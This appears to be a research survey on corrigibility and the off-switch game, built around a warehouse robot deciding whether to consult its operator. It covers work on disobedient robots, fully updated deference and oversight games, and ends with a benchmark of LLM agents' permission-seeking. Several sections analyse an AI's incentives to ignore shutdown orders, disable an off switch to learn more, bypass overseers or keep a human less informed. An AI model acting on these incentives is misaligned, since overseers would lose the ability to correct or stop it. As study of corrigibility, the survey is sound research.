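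| Chance of a hazardous rack | Value to neutral type | Value to cautious type | Robot's choice alone | Gain from consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +303 | +183 | Proceed | 0 |
| 22% | +151 | −42 | Proceed | 10 |
| 25% | +113 | −91 | Proceed | 23 |
| 30% | +49 | −167 | Halt | 37 |
| 40% | −78 | −305 | Halt | 0 |

The types disagree only when the chance of a hazard is between about 20% and 34%. Even then, asking gains at most about 40 points, so if the penalty for asking is 100, the robot should never consult the operator about a single grasp.

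These figures assume that the robot averages over types. More protective rules can make it less willing to ask. At the 30% rack, a robot that averages over types would give up as many as 37 points to consult her, while one that uses the tail average over the worst 30% of its belief would give up only 8. A robot that follows the worst-case rule would give up nothing, because in its worst case she is the cautious type and vetoes the grasp, which yields the same zero as halting. Minimax regret makes the robot more willing to ask. It would give up as many as 49 points, because halting could forfeit the 49 that the neutral type would have gained. An engineer who chooses the worst-case rule for safety therefore gets a robot that rarely makes risky grasps and rarely learns when the overseer would welcome them.

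### Approvals and questions about values

At the 30% rack, learning the operator's type is worth 0.75 × 49, or about 37 points, because the robot can then make the grasp if she is the neutral type instead of always halting. That is less than the 100-point penalty for asking, but the robot can reuse her answer at every similar rack. By the third grasp, the answer is worth 110 points, which exceeds the penalty. Over ten grasps, asking once about her values yields a net gain of about 268 points, whereas requesting approval each time loses about 63 points per grasp, or 633 in total.

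The result depends heavily on how accurate her answer is. If it points to the right type only 80% of the time, it adds 21 points per grasp, and asking is worthwhile only if there are at least five grasps to come. Even 80% may be optimistic, because people's stated attitudes to risk match their choices so poorly.

An approval permits only one grasp, but the robot can also use it as evidence about her values in later decisions. If the robot knows that she is one of these two types, shares its 30% estimate of a hazard and never errs, a single yes or no at this rack reveals which type she is, and the robot could then stop asking.

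The robot learns much less from most approvals. Both types would allow the grasp at a 10% rack, so her approval there leaves the robot's belief at 25%, however often she repeats it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove a related limit on learning from actions. If every action that is best for one goal is also best for another, the robot cannot become certain of the first goal by seeing a person take such an action, even if the person chooses almost perfectly. A robot that proposes only safe actions can get hundreds of approvals without learning how cautious its operator is.

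Asking for approval lets the operator veto a grasp for a reason that none of the robot's hypotheses includes, such as the pickers' fear of a fast-moving arm. A question about values only helps the robot choose among the hypotheses it already has. The robot should therefore ask about values when it expects many similar decisions, and ask for approval when a proposal is unusual or a mistake would be very serious.

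### Overseers who make mistakes

The off-switch result depends on the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's estimate of what it should do is fairly reliable and the toddler's is not.

They model a less extreme case with a noisily rational human, who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), as in the earlier examples. A person with β near zero almost always chooses correctly, and one with a very large β chooses almost at random.

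For a normal belief with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 100, the gain from deferring falls from 20 points with a perfect operator to 10.5 when β is 50. It reaches zero when β is 100, and at 200 the robot loses about 10 points by deferring. For normal beliefs in general, deferring helps exactly when

β < σ² / (2|μ|)

This is because, for every possible gain, the robot's belief also includes a loss of the same size. At the cut-off, the gains she loses by wrongly stopping good actions equal the losses she avoids by rightly stopping bad ones. The next table applies this to beliefs with a mean of 50.

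| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Gain with a perfect overseer | Largest β at which deferring helps | How often an overseer at that limit approves a proposal worth +50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 96 | 900 | 51% |
| 100 | 20 | 100 | 62% |
| 50 | 4 | 25 | 88% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 6.25 | 99.97% |

A very uncertain robot should defer even to someone only slightly better than chance, but if the robot is nearly certain, the person must be nearly perfect for deferring to make sense. A robot with no uncertainty should not defer to anyone who might make a mistake.

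Real overseers may also make errors that this model leaves out. An operator who approves everything out of habit gives the robot no information, so when the mean is positive, the robot gains nothing by deferring and still incurs the ask cost. An operator who halts everything near the end of a shift would make the robot lose the full 50 points. β would be a poor summary of either operator's behaviour.

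In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, giving the robot more uncertainty than its evidence supported strengthened its incentive to wait. But the robot also produced less value, because it made poor use of what it knew about the customer. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. Understating the uncertainty would make the robot hard to correct, so the researchers conclude that designers should represent the robot's actual uncertainty as accurately as possible.

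Benavoli and colleagues examined the opposite mistake, giving the robot no uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations, a robot received 30 noisy comparisons from a human and then had to act, defer or do nothing. It never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate of the human's utilities. It did defer under three methods that also tracked uncertainty, and the choice among them made little difference. The result follows from the mathematics, so it isn't independent evidence about real robots, but it does show that training a network to output one best guess, a common engineering shortcut, removes the robot's reason to consult anyone.

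### Robots that may disobey orders

In the off-switch game, a robot that defers has to accept the human's decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead considers a robot that hears an order and then decides whether to follow it. The robot treats each order as evidence about the human's reward function and takes the action that looks best given all the orders so far.

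Suppose the robot believes there is a 99% chance that a grasp is worth +200 to the operator and a 1% chance that it is worth −50. She orders it to stop. If β is 50, she would give this order by mistake 1.8% of the time when the grasp is worth +200, and correctly 73% of the time when it is worth −50. The order therefore raises the probability of −50 from 1% to 29%. The grasp's expected value is still +127, so the robot ignores her.

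Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot's assumptions are right and it correctly averages over its posterior, it never does worse in expectation than a robot that always obeys, and it does better unless the human is perfectly rational. As it learns, it comes to disobey only mistaken orders. In their simulations, with ten actions and ten features that the human might care about, the robot's obedience fell over time while its advantage over an obedient robot grew. Less rational humans eventually gained more from the robot's independence, but the robot took longer to learn what they wanted.

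The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate, which an engineer may have estimated from an operator's behaviour, perhaps on a different task. If the robot in the example believed that β was 20, it would consider a mistaken stop order extremely unlikely. The same order would then make it 99.5% sure that the grasp was harmful, and it would obey.

Milli and colleagues found that a simpler robot avoids this dependence. It ignores prior beliefs and picks the reward function that makes the human's orders most likely. Assuming the wrong β only rescales its estimate, so its actions don't change. It also follows the human's first order whenever some reward function makes that order the best choice. They therefore suggest that a method may be safer in practice even if it is slightly worse in theory.

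### When the AI's model is wrong

A more serious error is leaving a feature the human cares about out of the robot's hypotheses. If the warehouse robot's model omits the pickers' fear, the robot has to explain the operator's vetoes near them as slips or general caution. Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient, but it still ended up doing better than one that always obeyed. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

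Milli and colleagues also propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it infers a reward function from that order alone and checks whether that function would lead it to choose the action ordered. If the model is complete, the two actions should nearly always match. If they often differ, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

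*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how the test can fail. Suppose a fault in the robot's software makes it record "halt" and "slow down" as the same command. It would predict the operator's orders perfectly during the trial period, so it would pass. Afterwards, when it decided that she wanted it to halt, it might slow down instead. The test compares the robot's predictions with the robot's own records of her orders, so it can't detect an error in those records.

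Carey's main example is a programming mistake in the reward function. A robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a gamble worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. The gamble is therefore worth 2 when θ is 0 and −50 when θ is 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot believe the gamble is worth 2 + 52θ.

The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it calculates that the gamble is worth either 2 or 54, so it prefers the gamble whatever the human's type. It therefore learns nothing relevant from her objections and ignores a later order to shut down. The sign error and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of cases, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, she loses on average whatever orders she gives.

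The proof that deferring is never harmful assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct, and Carey's robot violates that assumption. This is a serious limitation of the proof, because an off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake. *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review of Russell's book, objects more broadly that designs based on uncertainty require one component after another to be "right enough", including the model of how people make mistakes.

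### Fully updated deference

Even a robot with a correct model has less reason to defer as it learns. If its belief has a mean of 50, reducing the standard deviation from 100 to 25 cuts the gain from deferring to a perfect overseer from 20 points to 0.2. The article *updated deference* objects on this basis that an AI that defers because people know more about its goals could instead learn what they know, and then have no reason to defer. A capable AI could foresee this and avoid being shut down now so that it could act on the complete information later.

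The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the objection in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An AI thinks that people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI infers that blue paperclips were wrong, but it can't tell which of the other two is right. If it has to choose at once, letting people take over may be better than guessing. But by its own standard, it would do better still to refuse to shut down, find out what people want, and then make it.

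Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their original paper. In their game, the robot can learn only from the human's decision about the switch. They noted that a robot with other sources of information might have reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

The warehouse example shows the robot's incentive to decide without the operator. Suppose she decides wrongly 10% of the time, whichever type she is. Deferring to her at the 30% rack is then worth about 29 points, while a robot that could learn her type some other way without losing points, and then decide alone, would get 37. The operator also benefits from those 8 extra points if the robot's model is right, but if it is wrong, the robot has given up the check that could have exposed the error.

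Alexander reports a short debate about this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose organisation MIRI raised the objection. Russell replied that the AI would let itself be switched off, for the same reasons as in the original game. He asked readers to think of an AI that starts with weak beliefs about what people want and gradually converges on an answer. This is a good reason to expect deference early on, when the AI is very uncertain and human reactions are its best evidence. But the AI may not defer once it is confident, or when it can learn just as well while avoiding shutdown.

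Some defenders of assistance games could accept that loss, because stopping an AI that has converged on the right reward function would be a mistake. Similarly, Milli and colleagues' robot eventually disobeys only bad orders. The disagreement is then about whether people can design an AI that reliably converges on the right answer. More evidence does not help if the true reward function was never among the AI's hypotheses.

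Russell also answered the complaint that assistance games only move the problem, because someone still has to write the rule by which the AI learns human preferences. He compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody knows the answer from memory, but a programmer can write an algorithm that finds it and prove the algorithm correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves, but argued that an AI with a faulty rule would pursue whatever it had learned and have no reason to accept correction. Both points seem right, since Russell's supports learning as a way to get the values right and Yudkowsky's concerns what happens if that fails.

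Yudkowsky and Russell also disagreed about whether anyone can build such an AI. Yudkowsky argued that developers do not know how to give a modern AI a goal like "maximise what people want, which you don't yet know". Russell replied that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. The Minecraft assistant AssistanceZero has since shown that neural networks can help play an assistance game, but this is weak evidence about general-purpose language models because the game took place in a small world with known rules.

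Designers cannot easily solve the problem by preventing the AI from learning. As *updated deference* argues, the AI has reason to defer only if people's choices reflect what is truly valuable, and in that case it can learn by watching them. If the AI believes it can never resolve its uncertainty, it will treat the average of its possible reward functions as a fixed goal.

The article suggests looking for an AI that believes its reasoning about values may be flawed in a way that more evidence would not fix. Such an AI would take an attempted shutdown as a sign that its conclusions were wrong, including those it had not yet reached. It is unclear how to formalise this, because an ordinary Bayesian AI would add the shutdown attempt to its evidence and become confident again.

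### A stop that does not depend on the AI's values

Carey considers the more direct approach of programming the robot to shut down on command, whatever its reward function implies. In the example with the sign error, the human can then order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one ignores the first order but has to obey the second before it does any harm, so it earns 0. The average reward is 0.9, whereas without the override the average is certain to be a loss.

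This works only if the robot cannot avoid the situation in which the command applies. If another route leads to the same gamble without passing the shutdown button, the faulty robot takes it, and the loss returns. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because it also gives a working robot a reason to shut down immediately and produce nothing.

Another proposal gives the robot exactly as much reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing. In one version that Carey examines, the robot then has no strong reason to seek or avoid the shutdown button, so a trivial difference can determine what it does. It accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the button if it can gain a little by reusing the button's parts.

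Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that can override the rest of the system. The robot should have no reason to remove or evade the module, and a slight reason to keep it, even if the robot's reward function or beliefs are wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one. The lexicographic utility that puts obedience first is one attempt to create this incentive, but it too requires the AI to correctly recognise a command to shut down.

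For the warehouse robot, a switch that cuts power to the motors may be enough, because the robot is unlikely to plan a way around it. The operator can then use the robot's uncertainty to improve its decisions without relying on that uncertainty to make it stop. An AI that can predict and preempt people's attempts to stop it also needs a design that removes its reasons to interfere.

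## When the AI sees a danger that the overseer cannot see

The robot's cameras and force sensors now show that a shelf bracket at the loaded rack is giving way. Given this hazard, the fast grasp averages −840 for the operator under the values in the warehouse table. She knows her own values but cannot see the bracket, so she still puts the chance of a hazardous rack at 30% and values the grasp at +49. The robot does not know her values.

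In the off-switch game, a robot could safely defer to a rational overseer because she knew whether the robot's action was good for her. This operator doesn't know that, so she can reason perfectly from what she knows and still approve a grasp that has a 70% chance of toppling the stack.

### The moves and the payoff

Tong models this as a game between the robot and the operator, who share a reward. The game starts with two random draws, one for the condition of the rack, which only the robot observes, and one for the operator's type, which only she knows. Both players know that the rack is hazardous with probability q = 30% and that the operator is the concerned type with probability b = 50%. A concerned operator, like the one in the story, has the values in the table, while an unconcerned one never prefers halting the grasp, even at a hazardous rack.

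The robot's pretrained software proposes the grasp, and the robot then chooses whether to proceed or ask. At the same time, the operator chooses whether to trust the robot or oversee it.

- If the robot proceeds, the grasp happens and she cannot stop it.
- If the robot asks and she trusts it, the grasp happens and the pair lose the ask cost of 100.
- If the robot asks and she oversees it, she either allows the grasp or halts it for this round, and the pair again lose 100.

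Overseeing can have a cost of its own, but Tong sets it to zero in the warehouse. The value of carrying out the grasp is

f(θ, ω) = Σ_x O_ω(x) R_θ(x)

where ω is the condition of the rack, O_ω(x) is the chance of result x in that condition, and R_θ(x) is that result's value to an operator of type θ. The robot knows O_ω and the operator knows R_θ, so neither can calculate the sum alone. For the concerned type it comes to +430 at a sound rack and −840 at a hazardous one.

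### The asking and oversight thresholds

Suppose the two players have agreed that the robot will ask only at hazardous racks. When it asks, the operator then knows that the bracket is failing. The concerned type halts the grasp, which saves 840 points, while the unconcerned type lets it continue. The pair lose 100 points either way, so asking at a hazardous rack gains, on average,

840b − 100.

This is positive when b exceeds b* = 100/840, or about 0.12. At b = 0.5, the gain is 320 points at a hazardous rack. Since 30% of racks are hazardous, the agreement is worth an average of 96 points per proposal. The chance of a hazard, q, does not appear in b* because it affects how often the robot asks, but not whether asking at a hazardous rack is worthwhile.

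Without such an agreement, the operator may treat the request as routine and judge the grasp by what she already believed. Tong calls this a myopic rule. The concerned type then halts the grasp only if q exceeds the threshold that a log of her vetoes would reveal:

q* = 430 / (430 + 840) = 430/1270, or about 0.34.

Her estimate of 30% is just below this, so she would let the grasp go ahead. The robot can predict her answer. Asking would only lower the average result from −840 to −940, so the robot does not ask, and the stack probably falls. The same thing happens whenever b is above b* and q is at or below q*, a region that Tong calls a "slab" of avoidable harm.

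The next table gives the results for the concerned operator, including ask costs.

| Arrangement | Sound rack | Hazardous rack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot always proceeds | +430 | −840 | +49 |
| The robot always asks, and she goes by her 30% estimate | +330 | −940 | −51 |
| The robot asks only at hazardous racks, and she knows this | +430 | −100 | +271 |

An engineer who responds to an accident by making the robot ask for approval every time would move it from the top row to the middle row, which is worse.

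The failure also depends on the game's rule that the robot cannot drop the proposal itself. A real robot that knew about the bracket could usually leave the item on the shelf, which is worth zero and causes no delay. It would hesitate only if it took seriously the possibility that the overseer was the unconcerned type. That type is odd because she must not mind accidents at all, given that a hazardous rack produces only accidents and an occasional normal pick.

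Tong's example from software is more convincing. An AI coding agent proposes to rewrite a company's login code, then discovers that the change will expose a hidden bug and cause intermittent login failures when many people use the system. The chief executive who supervises it has no technical background and might care more about either performance or reliability. The agent can't be sure that she wants it to drop the change, so it has a real reason to consult her.

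### What makes a warning credible

A warning is credible if the operator knows that the robot would probably not have given it at a sound rack. Benavoli and colleagues use the standard rule for signalling games, in which one player sends a message about something only that player knows. The receiver's belief must follow from Bayes' rule and the sender's strategy. The human is the sender in their game, whereas here it is the robot. If the robot asks at every hazardous rack and at a share x of sound ones, then

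P(hazardous | the robot asks) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70x).

If the robot raises no false alarms, a request proves that the rack is hazardous. If it asks at every rack, the operator's estimate of the chance of a hazard stays at 30%. Because that estimate starts so close to her threshold for halting the grasp, she would halt it on request as long as the robot asked at fewer than 84% of sound racks.

Each false alarm still loses 100 points, and the concerned type also loses a grasp worth 430. With b at 0.5, the average gain over always proceeding is 96 − 220.5x, which reaches zero when x is about 44%. A robot with mediocre sensors can therefore give useful warnings, provided the operator knows roughly how often those warnings are wrong.

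The robot has no incentive to raise a false alarm deliberately, because it shares the operator's reward and would lose the same points. Once both understand the convention, neither gains by departing from it. But a pattern in which the robot never asks can also persist. Bayes' rule then doesn't determine what an unexpected request would mean, so the operator can go on treating any request as routine, which gives the robot no reason to start asking.

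An engineer may therefore have to establish the convention from outside, perhaps with a separate alarm for hazards the sensors have detected. Tong recommends designing the interface so that requests are credible, or scarce and therefore informative.

### The effect of a heavier safety weight

Suppose the concerned operator multiplies harms by 1.3. A grasp at a hazardous rack is then worth −1,092 to her, which lowers both thresholds:

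- b* = 100/1092, or about 0.09
- q* = 430/1522, or about 0.28

Her 30% estimate is now above q*. She values the grasp at −26.6, so she would halt it whenever the robot asked, even if she learned nothing from the request. The robot can rely on this, so it asks at the hazardous rack and the stack does not fall.

She would also halt the grasp at a sound rack, but there the robot goes ahead without asking and earns her 430 points. Her average is +271, the same as for the less cautious operator who understood the warning. She benefits only because the robot's inspection is accurate, since in this game she can't stop a robot that proceeds.

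The exponential operator and the tail-watcher also halt the grasp at 30%, so the robot could rely on either in the same way.

Caution protects an operator much less when hazards are rare. To stop the grasp based on her initial estimate alone, she needs a safety weight above 430(1 − q)/(840q).

| Her estimate of the chance of a hazard | Safety weight above which she intervenes |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.19 |
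| 20% | 2.05 |
| 5% | 9.7 |
| 1% | 51 |

An operator with a weight of 51 would give up 51,000 points of output to save one stack that would otherwise certainly topple. Making operators this cautious would ruin ordinary warehouse work. A credible warning avoids this problem, because any operator who minds accidents will stop a grasp she knows is hazardous.

### Learning from accidents and paying to signal

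Tong also considers the case where the robot repeatedly proposes the same grasp and the rack's condition stays the same. The operator then learns from the results. She can notice that this robot tends to drop things when it retrieves them quickly, even if she doesn't understand shelf brackets.

In the warehouse, one grasp at a hazardous rack is always enough to make the overseer intervene when the robot next asks. An accident convinces her that the rack is hazardous, and even a normal pick raises her estimate to 46%, which is above her threshold. But that first grasp has a 90% chance of causing an accident.

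Learning takes longer when the evidence is subtler. For cases in which sound and hazardous racks can produce the same results at different rates, Tong proves that

L/η ≤ average number of grasps needed ≤ (L + M)/η.

L is the distance in log-odds from the operator's initial estimate to her threshold. η is the average evidence that one grasp provides about the hazard, and M is the most evidence for a hazard that one grasp can provide. Suppose the only sign of a failing bracket were misaligned picks, which occurred in 30% of grasps instead of 20%. If her threshold stayed at 33.9%, she would need an average of between 6 and 21 grasps to cross it from an estimate of 30%, and between 81 and 95 from an estimate of 5%.

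The robot can also give up points to send a signal that prevents later accidents. In this version, the operator decides whether to oversee before she can take the robot's request into account. The robot gives up 100 points to make the request, but the current grasp goes ahead and causes an accident. Afterwards she realises that the robot asks only at hazardous racks, and she halts the grasp in every later round.

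Tong compares this policy with a robot that proceeds forever. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, signalling gains

(840bγ − 100) / (1 − γ),

so it is worthwhile when b exceeds b*/γ. With γ at 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.12 to 0.13. The increase is small because the robot only has to wait one round for the benefit.

But a robot that always proceeds is a weak baseline. In the warehouse, the result of the first grasp changes the operator's mind anyway, so the robot could save the 100 points and start asking in the next round. Signalling is more useful when accidents are rare or hard to interpret. Tong does not compare the two routes in general, and the best policy over many rounds remains unknown.

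The model also leaves open what happens when two of its assumptions fail. The threshold results assume that the operator's type and the condition of the rack are independent, but cautious operators might keep their racks in better repair. The model resets the physical situation every round, whereas a toppled stack would still be blocking the aisle when the robot proposed its next grasp.

### When an ideal assistant should not always defer

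At sound racks, Tong's robot bypasses the operator partly to save the ask cost. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an ideal assistant may have reason to bypass a perfectly rational human even when the ask cost is zero. In the warehouse example with no ask cost, a robot that always asked would earn the concerned operator +49 on average, because she would always say yes. A robot that asked only at hazardous racks would earn her +301.

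In their main example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it could run is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

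If the AI always waits for approval, a user with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code averages −1 for her. A user with version 2.0 accepts, because it averages +2. The overall average is 1. The pair do better if the AI runs legacy code immediately and waits only when it has modern code. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so she accepts on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4. The −1 comes from the one case in which the AI runs code that she would have stopped if she had known everything. The pair accept that small loss because requests would not identify modern code if the AI also asked about legacy code.

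Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss if the human's information makes its own redundant. If the AI's information makes the human's redundant, it never needs to defer. Giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three system versions, a user who sees only the first digit of the version number should have an AI that always waits, and the pair's average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the AI should run one kind of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. Her extra knowledge lets them run the code in every case except the worst, but only if she can infer from the AI's request which kind of code it has.

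Communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the AI one more possible message changes it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. But if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is again an optimal arrangement in which it always defers. In the file example, telling the user the type of code would raise the average to 2. Similarly, if a warehouse robot can explain what is wrong with the bracket and the operator believes it, the robot doesn't need to rely on the mere fact of asking.

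They also study a human who ignores what the AI's request reveals, much like Tong's myopic operator. Giving such a person more information can make the results worse. In one example, the pair average 1/3 when she can distinguish three situations and 1/2 when she can distinguish only two. The better-informed human vetoes requests in a situation that is bad on average because she doesn't realise that the AI has already filtered out the harmful cases. An AI that shares her goals could therefore have an incentive to keep her less informed, and this is a good reason to teach operators what a request means.

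These results assume a single round, a known game and no penalty for asking for human feedback. Garber and colleagues leave open how often their examples resemble real situations. They also warn that the payoff may omit some things a person cares about, in which case a policy that maximises the payoff by avoiding shutdown may be bad for her.

### Putting deference ahead of the task

An engineer could instead make the AI defer even when this lowers the expected payoff. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five separate objectives, in order of priority: deferring to the human, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never compensate for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that in the one-round game such an AI always waits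 for the human, whatever either of them can observe.

Waiting alone does not prevent the accident, because if the robot says nothing, the operator approves the grasp based on her +49. Nayebi's truthfulness objective penalises false statements but not silence, so the robot's reason to mention the bracket comes from the task objective, which has the lowest priority. That should be enough, because speaking up doesn't conflict with any higher-priority objective. If the robot tells her the truth about every rack and waits each time, she averages +201 after the penalties for asking. This is 70 points less than with selective warnings, but she can veto every grasp.

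Nayebi also proves that deference and benefit to the human are logically independent, so an AI can always defer and still do harm on average. To guarantee a non-negative average, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the AI off whenever her information makes acting look worse than stopping. The warehouse operator does this. Without a warning, her average is +49 before ask costs, which satisfies the guarantee even though the stack still falls at most hazardous racks.

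### The Oversight Game

Tong took the AI's choice between proceeding and asking, and the human's choice between trusting and overseeing, from *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025). That game has many steps, and both players see the same situation. The paper studies how an existing AI and its overseer can learn when oversight is worthwhile. The AI does not try to learn the human's reward function.

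Overman and Bayati's main theorem has two conditions. The first is that the game has a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's value whenever that player alone changes strategy. The human's value therefore equals the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the AI's strategy. The second condition, which they call the ask-burden assumption, is that this remainder does not fall when the AI switches from asking to proceeding. Roughly, the human must not benefit from questions for their own sake.

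Under these conditions, if the AI gains by proceeding instead of asking in some situation, the human does not lose. When the AI gains, the potential does not fall. The change in the human's value is the change in the potential plus the change in a remainder, which does not fall either.

A designer can satisfy both conditions by giving the players the same reward, but the theorem then adds little, because anything that benefits one player benefits the other by definition. The warehouse accident can also still happen. If the operator will trust the robot anyway, proceeding at the hazardous rack yields −840 and asking yields −940. Switching from asking to proceeding benefits both players, consistent with the theorem, but the stack still falls. The theorem holds the overseer's behaviour fixed, whereas preventing this accident requires her to change how she responds to a request.

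If the players can avoid all unsafe actions, some pair of safe strategies has the lowest oversight cost, and neither player can lower that cost alone without giving up safety. If each human correction also reduces future task performance by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, this bound is 100 times the maximum loss from one correction.

Overman and Bayati tested the game in a grid of dirt paths and grass. They trained an AI to reach a goal, then placed lava across its usual routes. The simulated human could recognise immediate danger but knew nothing about the goal, and corrected the AI by choosing a safe move at random. The penalty was 50 points for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. As the two players learned, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the rate of intervention fell from about 50% to 28.2%.

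In another version, asking reduced only the AI's reward, by 0.05, and overseeing reduced only the human's, by 0.5. The AI learned to ask at about 40% of steps and the human to oversee at about 32%, still with no violations. This good result comes from one small simulation, and the theory adds little reassurance. When private rewards differ from a shared reward by at most κ, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) if the AI switches to proceeding. With κ at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, that bound is 200 points, four times the penalty for entering lava.

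The other experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tasks for AI assistants that use software tools. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 pm. The assistant might misidentify the guests, and the user hasn't said when their access should end. In this scenario, the assistant averages −32 points if it always proceeds, about −18 if it always asks, and about +21 if it asks only at the two risky steps.

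Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion parameters, one as the assistant and one as the human. They used 114 scenarios for training and 30 for testing, and repeated the training ten times.

| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| Simulated human oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

Early in training, both models already intervened at about 85% of risky steps, but also at 40–50% of safe steps. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning when to leave each other alone, which is useful because needless requests waste attention and make warnings less informative.

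The test is easier than real oversight in several ways. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, built the scenarios and estimated their risks. The description of a risky step often mentions what information is missing, such as an end time for the guests' access. If the assistant asks, oversight always prevents the violation. Most importantly for the warehouse problem, both models read the same description, so the assistant never has to convince an overseer of a danger that only the assistant can see.

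### Shared goals and known overseer types

The models differ in what they take for granted about the two players.

| Model | Goals | What the AI knows about the overseer's type | Private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong | Identical | Two possible types, with known values and probabilities | The AI knows the danger, the human knows her values |
| Garber and colleagues | Identical | Her preferences are part of an unknown state with known probabilities | Each may know something the other does not |
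| Overman and Bayati | Identical in the main experiments, though the theory allows some differences | No uncertainty about her type | None |

If the robot and the operator had different goals, the robot's warnings could become uninformative. Suppose the manufacturer penalised the robot for dropped items but not for lost time. The robot would then gain by warning even when a rack was sound, so an operator who understood its incentives would learn little from a warning. Warnings might still be useful if the goals differed only slightly, but none of Tong's results covers that case.

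Once the robot has seen the failing bracket, it can decide to warn the overseer without knowing whether her safety weight is 1 or 1.3, or whether she is averse to risk. If the warning is credible and the penalty for asking is 100, asking is worthwhile when there is at least a 12% chance that she is the concerned type. The robot would need a more precise estimate of her type if the hazardous rack still offered a good chance of a fast pick, because some operators would then want to accept the danger.

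## How language-model agents decide whether to ask

Tong's robot can work out whether to ask because it has a list of overseer types and how much each type values each result. A language-model agent that tidies folders or books hotels has only an instruction, some context and habits from training. Researchers can still compare its behaviour with the theory, which implies that certain changes in a situation should change what the agent does. For example, an agent should tolerate less doubt before asking when a mistake would be serious or permanent.

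### Matched pairs of scenarios

Pochampally built DelegationBench around such changes. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair, a user asks the model to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. In the first scenario, the proposed action is to move a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. In the second, it is to delete the thumbnail permanently.

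The operator's veto threshold shows why this difference should matter. Suppose removing an unwanted file gains 1 point, and removing a wanted one loses 4 if the user can restore it and 99 if she can't. The agent can then move a file to the Trash if the chance of a mistake is at most 20%, but should delete it permanently only if the chance is below 1%. An agent with 5% doubt should therefore be willing to move the file to the Trash but not to delete it permanently.

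Pochampally ran ten models five times on every scenario. The next table shows how much less often each model acted, in percentage points, when the stakes rose or the action became irreversible. It also shows the effect of wording and how often the models asked.

| Model | Drop with higher stakes | Drop when irreversible | Largest shift from wording | Asks when judging | Asks when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
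| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7 | 46.7 | 8.3 | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.0 | 45.0 | 30.0 | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.0 | 63.3 | 8.3 | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0 | 16.7 | 47.5 | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.3 | 16.7 | 52.5 | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 11.7 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 4.2 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 15.0 | 36.7 | 17.1 | 40.0% | 6.7% |
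| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 20.0 | 23.8 | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7 | 26.7 | 17.5 | 23.4% | 5.7% |

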